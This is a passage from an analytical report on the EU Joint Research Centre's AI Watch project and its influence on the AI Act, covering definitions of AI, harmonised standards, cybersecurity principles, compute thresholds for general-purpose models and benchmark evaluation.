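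The report was not independent, because DG CONNECT co-wrote it and helped to fund it, although there is no sign that DG CONNECT distorted the results. The OECD study has the same problem, since the EU helped to finance it and two of its seven authors worked in the Commission's AI Office.

### National AI strategies

The Joint Research Centre also reviewed national AI strategies. It wanted the first edition, on the situation in 2019, to help governments compare their plans and find areas for collaboration. With the OECD, it sorted national measures into five policy areas: human capital, bringing research to market, networking, regulation and infrastructure. Readers could then look up, for example, how several countries planned to train more AI specialists.

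National governments helped check the information about themselves, so the reviews describe official policy reliably but are a weak basis for judging it. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission said that one purpose of the new framework was to track how countries carried out their national strategies, which suggests that AI Watch had not covered this well enough.

By 2024, 23 of the 27 member states had adopted a national AI strategy. The Commission presented this as evidence that the Coordinated Plan had succeeded. The plan may well have encouraged slower governments to adopt one, but four of the 23 already had strategies when it appeared, and others might have written one anyway.

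### AI in public services

AI Watch studied AI in public services by collecting examples. Its 2020 study covered 230 cases in European public administrations, such as chatbots that answer citizens' questions, and its 2022 study drew on a larger collection. The researchers found cases through published sources and contacts in national administrations.

Such a collection is a good way to learn what governments use AI for. An official who is considering a chatbot, for example, can find others who have tried one. But the collection can't show how common AI is, because the researchers did not take a random sample of public bodies. A country that publicises its projects, or whose officials answer requests for information, will appear to use more AI than one that doesn't. A small pilot also counts the same as a system that handles every tax return in a country. The larger number of cases in 2022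 doesn't prove that use had grown, since the researchers may have searched more thoroughly.

Measuring how common AI is would require a survey that asks a representative group of organisations the same questions. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had begun collecting such data on businesses by the time AI Watch ended. The JRC published another report on AI adoption in 2026, as part of its wider research.

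### Skills and education

To study the supply of AI skills, JRC researchers searched for AI keywords in the descriptions of university programmes on StudyPortals, a website that lists programmes taught in English. The results are therefore likely to favour countries such as the Netherlands, where universities teach many degrees in English, over countries where they teach mostly in the local language. This bias also affects the investment estimates, because the JRC used the course data to calculate AI's share of teachers' and specialists' pay.

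Other JRC teams studied digital skills and the use of AI in schools. The 2022 edition of DigComp, the JRC's framework of digital skills for citizens, added examples about AI, such as recognising when a service uses it. DigComp is older than AI Watch and was never part of it.

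## What did the JRC contribute to the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, must meet requirements that include data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Chatbots and some other systems have only transparency duties, and most AI faces no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, and providers of models that pose systemic risk have extra duties.

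The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same regulation added a ninth ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

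The JRC has advised on the AI Act since 2020, but little of this work carried the AI Watch name. The main exceptions were the definition of AI and two surveys of technical standards. Other JRC researchers, including Emilia Gómez of HUMAINT, did most of the rest.

### Whose definition of AI is in the Act?

The Joint Research Centre says it played an "instrumental role" in informing the Act's terminology and risk classification. This claim is easiest to check for the definition of AI, because AI Watch published its own definition more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

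| | AI Watch (2020), after the Expert Group | Commission proposal (2021) | Final Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Software, possibly with hardware, that people design | Software | A machine-based system |
| Purpose | A complex goal | Objectives that people define | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| How it works | Perceives its environment, interprets data, reasons and decides on the best action | Uses a technique from an annexed list | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
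| Result | An action | Content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Adaptation | Can learn from the effects of earlier actions | Not mentioned | May adapt after deployment |

The Act's final definition of AI follows the OECD's almost word for word. The OECD had revised its definition in November 2023, a month before EU lawmakers agreed on the Act. Even the definition in the 2021 proposal was closer to the OECD's than to AI Watch's, since the OECD's 2019 version already referred to human-defined objectives and to predictions, recommendations and decisions.

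The proposal's annex is closer to AI Watch's work. It listed machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. AI Watch's taxonomy has domains for learning and reasoning, and places searching and optimisation under planning. But these are standard divisions of the field, which the Commission could have found in a textbook. Lawmakers later dropped the list. There is clearer evidence that the proposal influenced AI Watch, which took the proposal's definition into account in the taxonomy's second edition.

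The two definitions also had different purposes. AI Watch used its definition to compile statistics, and its totals for a country would barely change if its keywords wrongly included a few companies. The Act's definition has legal consequences, so a company that misjudges whether its product is an AI system could break the law.

The JRC's timeline gives little evidence of what the JRC contributed to the risk classification either. HUMAINT had studied reoffending predictions and AI's effects on jobs before the proposal, and the Act's high-risk list covers both law enforcement and employment. But the timeline's most direct study of risk levels, a 2022 article on facial processing, applied categories the Commission had already proposed. The timeline does not name any term or category that lawmakers took from JRC research.

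The JRC also says it helped policymakers define "general-purpose AI", "foundation models" and "generative AI", and that its scientists advised at some of the most critical stages of the negotiations. This is plausible, because the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and lawmakers had to write one while the technology was changing quickly. However, an adviser's influence on private negotiations is hard to verify. In 2022, JRC researchers published a glossary of human-centric AI, which collects definitions from standards, legal texts and scientific papers.

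In their brief *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence* (2026), Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues similarly describe EU policy and science developing together. The law firm King & Spalding criticises the brief for offering little comparison or self-criticism in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a client alert for companies outside the EU. The firm points to their admission that only implementation can show how the burden of compliance falls on companies of different sizes. The firm's clients have an interest in lighter rules, but the criticism is fair.

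### Standards for high-risk systems

The JRC's work on standards is easier to trace. The Act describes the requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to turn them into technical instructions. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee of over 300 experts to write these standards.

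In a 2021 report, AI Watch matched existing international standards to the requirements in the Commission's proposal. A 2023 update on the standards of the engineering association IEEE carried the AI Watch name, although the project had ended. That year, Josep Soler Garrido and other JRC researchers also analysed the European committee's preliminary work plan, but not under that name.

The main gap was that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, 2024). For example, a company could protect its reputation from the effects of biased recruitment software without doing much for the applicants the software wrongly rejects.

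The Commission had requested standards on ten subjects. The gap affected several of them:

| Subject | Problem with existing international standards | What the JRC brief asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | They define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives | Find the foreseeable risks to people, and test whether the safeguards work |
| Data | They do not tie data checks to the risks of the particular system | Criteria for choosing quality measures, and evidence that the choice was suitable |
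| Cybersecurity | General IT standards miss attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data | Security objectives that testers can verify |
| Quality management | The main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims from the Act | Procedures that cover the product from design to use |

Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted standards to contain clear requirements, because a document that only gives advice cannot support a presumption of conformity. They also accepted that no standard could set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, because a 95% success rate might be fine for one product and dangerous for another. Standards should therefore specify how a provider chooses and justifies its threshold. This is sensible, but it leaves much to the provider's judgement, and an authority may find it hard to show that a well-documented threshold is too low.

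The brief warned that the standards had to be ready well before August 2026. JRC scientists could identify the gaps, but the committee had to agree on how to fill them, and it missed its original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, while the others are still under development. The delay was one of the EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

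### Cybersecurity and autonomous vehicles

Another JRC team, also outside AI Watch, studied the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems. Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, set out these principles:

- The requirement applies to the whole AI system, of which the model is only one component.
- The provider should assess the security risks of that system and take measures against them.
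- Security work should continue throughout the system's life and combine ordinary cybersecurity with controls specific to AI.
- Methods for securing AI models have limits, so some systems that use new techniques may be unable to comply.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Even if nobody can trick the model, an intruder with a stolen password could change patients' records before the model reads them, or reorder the list afterwards. The hospital therefore needs secure accounts and databases as well as a secure model. A model with a known weakness may still be acceptable if the rest of the system makes the weakness hard to exploit, for instance because staff check unusual results.

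Junklewitz and colleagues analysed the Commission's proposal, which did not yet include the separate cybersecurity duty that applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk themselves. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in both sets of provisions, so the JRC's principles left legal questions unresolved.

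In a 2021 report on autonomous vehicles, David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez applied the Expert Group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI to self-driving cars. A self-driving car combines several AI systems, such as those that detect pedestrians, predict their movements and choose a path. Each can fail in its own way, so the report treats a car as a set of systems to assess separately. The report is only indirectly relevant to the Act, which leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle safety laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account.

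### The expert pool on general-purpose AI

After lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, the JRC studied the chapter on general-purpose models internally and concluded that the chapter needed more research. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 external experts with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces this chapter. The experts wrote six reports, which the JRC announced in October 2025. The reports give the experts' opinions, which the JRC and the Commission do not necessarily share.

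#### Measuring training compute

A model poses systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the use of compute as a rough guide to capability. More compute has generally produced better models, companies can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. There are two ways to estimate it:

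- **From the hardware:** multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they actually achieve, usually 20–60%.
- **From the model:** multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to update the model.

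Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens, the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the shortcut works well here. The hardware method also gives a plausible result. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would have needed about 67 days, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

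Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates, and that regulators compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold. A large difference between the estimates could mean that a company has left something out. Elsewhere in the report, they favour the hardware method because it is simpler and reveals less about how a company trains its models.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The experts would include any that directly contributes to updating the final model. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss nearly all the compute. The experts would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data that developers could reuse for other models, although the Act's recitals mention synthetic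 data generation among the activities that count.

They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exclude Llama 3.1. They argue that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10–20 most advanced models. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

The main objection, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge, is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss increasingly capable models. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice and assess it. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering a question, which has become an important source of improvement. The case for 10²⁶ is therefore mainly about how many models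 the AI Office can examine properly, so it depends as much on staffing as on science.

#### Deciding which models are general-purpose

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses which models fall under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act refers to models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify how to measure either quality.

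They started from the 14 cognitive abilities that Songül Tolan and colleagues had used in HUMAINT's labour-market study. Two of the four authors, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, had also helped design AI Watch's benchmark database. This is one of the few clear cases of research from the AI Watch years contributing to work on applying the Act.

To keep testing manageable, the team chose four of the abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The test would then work like this:

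1. An AI model rates how much of each ability a test question demands. The researchers' existing collection has over 16,000 rated questions.
2. The model under assessment answers the questions.
3. For each ability, the assessors find the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. They ignore questions that demand more of another ability, since a model might fail a logic puzzle only because it misread the text.
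4. They compare the levels with human performance. At level 3, for instance, about one person in 1,000 would succeed.
5. They combine the four scores into a single measure of generality.

The formula used in the last step can change the result. For example, a model that scores 4 in three abilities and 1 in reasoning has an ordinary average of 3.25, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is about 2.3. If the threshold were 3, the model would count as general-purpose under the ordinary average but not under the harmonic mean. Burden and colleagues leave both the formula and the threshold to policymakers.

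The human comparison is also difficult at the top of the scale, because researchers would need to test around 100,000 people to confirm that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem. The method gives a much fuller picture of a model than its training compute does, but it is expensive to set up and a provider can use it only after training the model.

#### The other four reports

- Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing a model's abilities or answers before and after a modification, or using indirect measures such as the compute and data that went into the change.
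- The report on high-impact capabilities in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* condenses the results of many benchmarks into a few numbers, which regulators could use to identify the most advanced models.
- *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* covers risks that come from wide use, such as a bias that matters more when millions of people rely on the same model.
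- The remaining report examines the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risks.

### What entered the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* came out in July 2025, three months before the six reports. The experts had already contributed during the public consultation, and the JRC says their work informed the guidelines.

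The Commission chose a much simpler test of generality than the one Burden and colleagues proposed. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The test is practical because providers can apply it before training, but it is a weak indicator of how well a model performs. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes it as a general rule, so exceptions are possible.

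The guidelines have more in common with the report on compute. In an annex, the Commission describes the same two methods for estimating compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's design. It also uses compute to judge modifications, so a company that changes someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the change took more than a third of the original training compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss compute as one such indirect measure.

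These similarities fit the JRC's account but do not prove it, because AI researchers already used both estimation methods widely. The Commission kept the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, and would need a separate legal act to raise it.

### Benchmarks and proportionate testing

Several of the expert reports rely on benchmarks, which JRC researchers had examined critically in a 2025 literature review. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Transparency & oversight* page, the review identifies nine challenges. One familiar problem is that test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. Burden and colleagues cite the review when they reject simple averages across benchmarks. For example, a score of 50% is barely better than chance on a test where guessing gives 45%, but more impressive where guessing gives 33%.

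JRC and AI Office staff also co-wrote a paper in the journal *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Proportionality is the principle of EU law that a measure should suit its aim and go no further than necessary. For AI models, this means weighing the effort a test takes against what it could reveal about a serious risk. A check that takes a few hours may be enough for a model much like its predecessor, while a model with new abilities in biology might justify weeks of work by specialists. The AI Office, which the JRC advises, has to make such choices when it enforces the Act.
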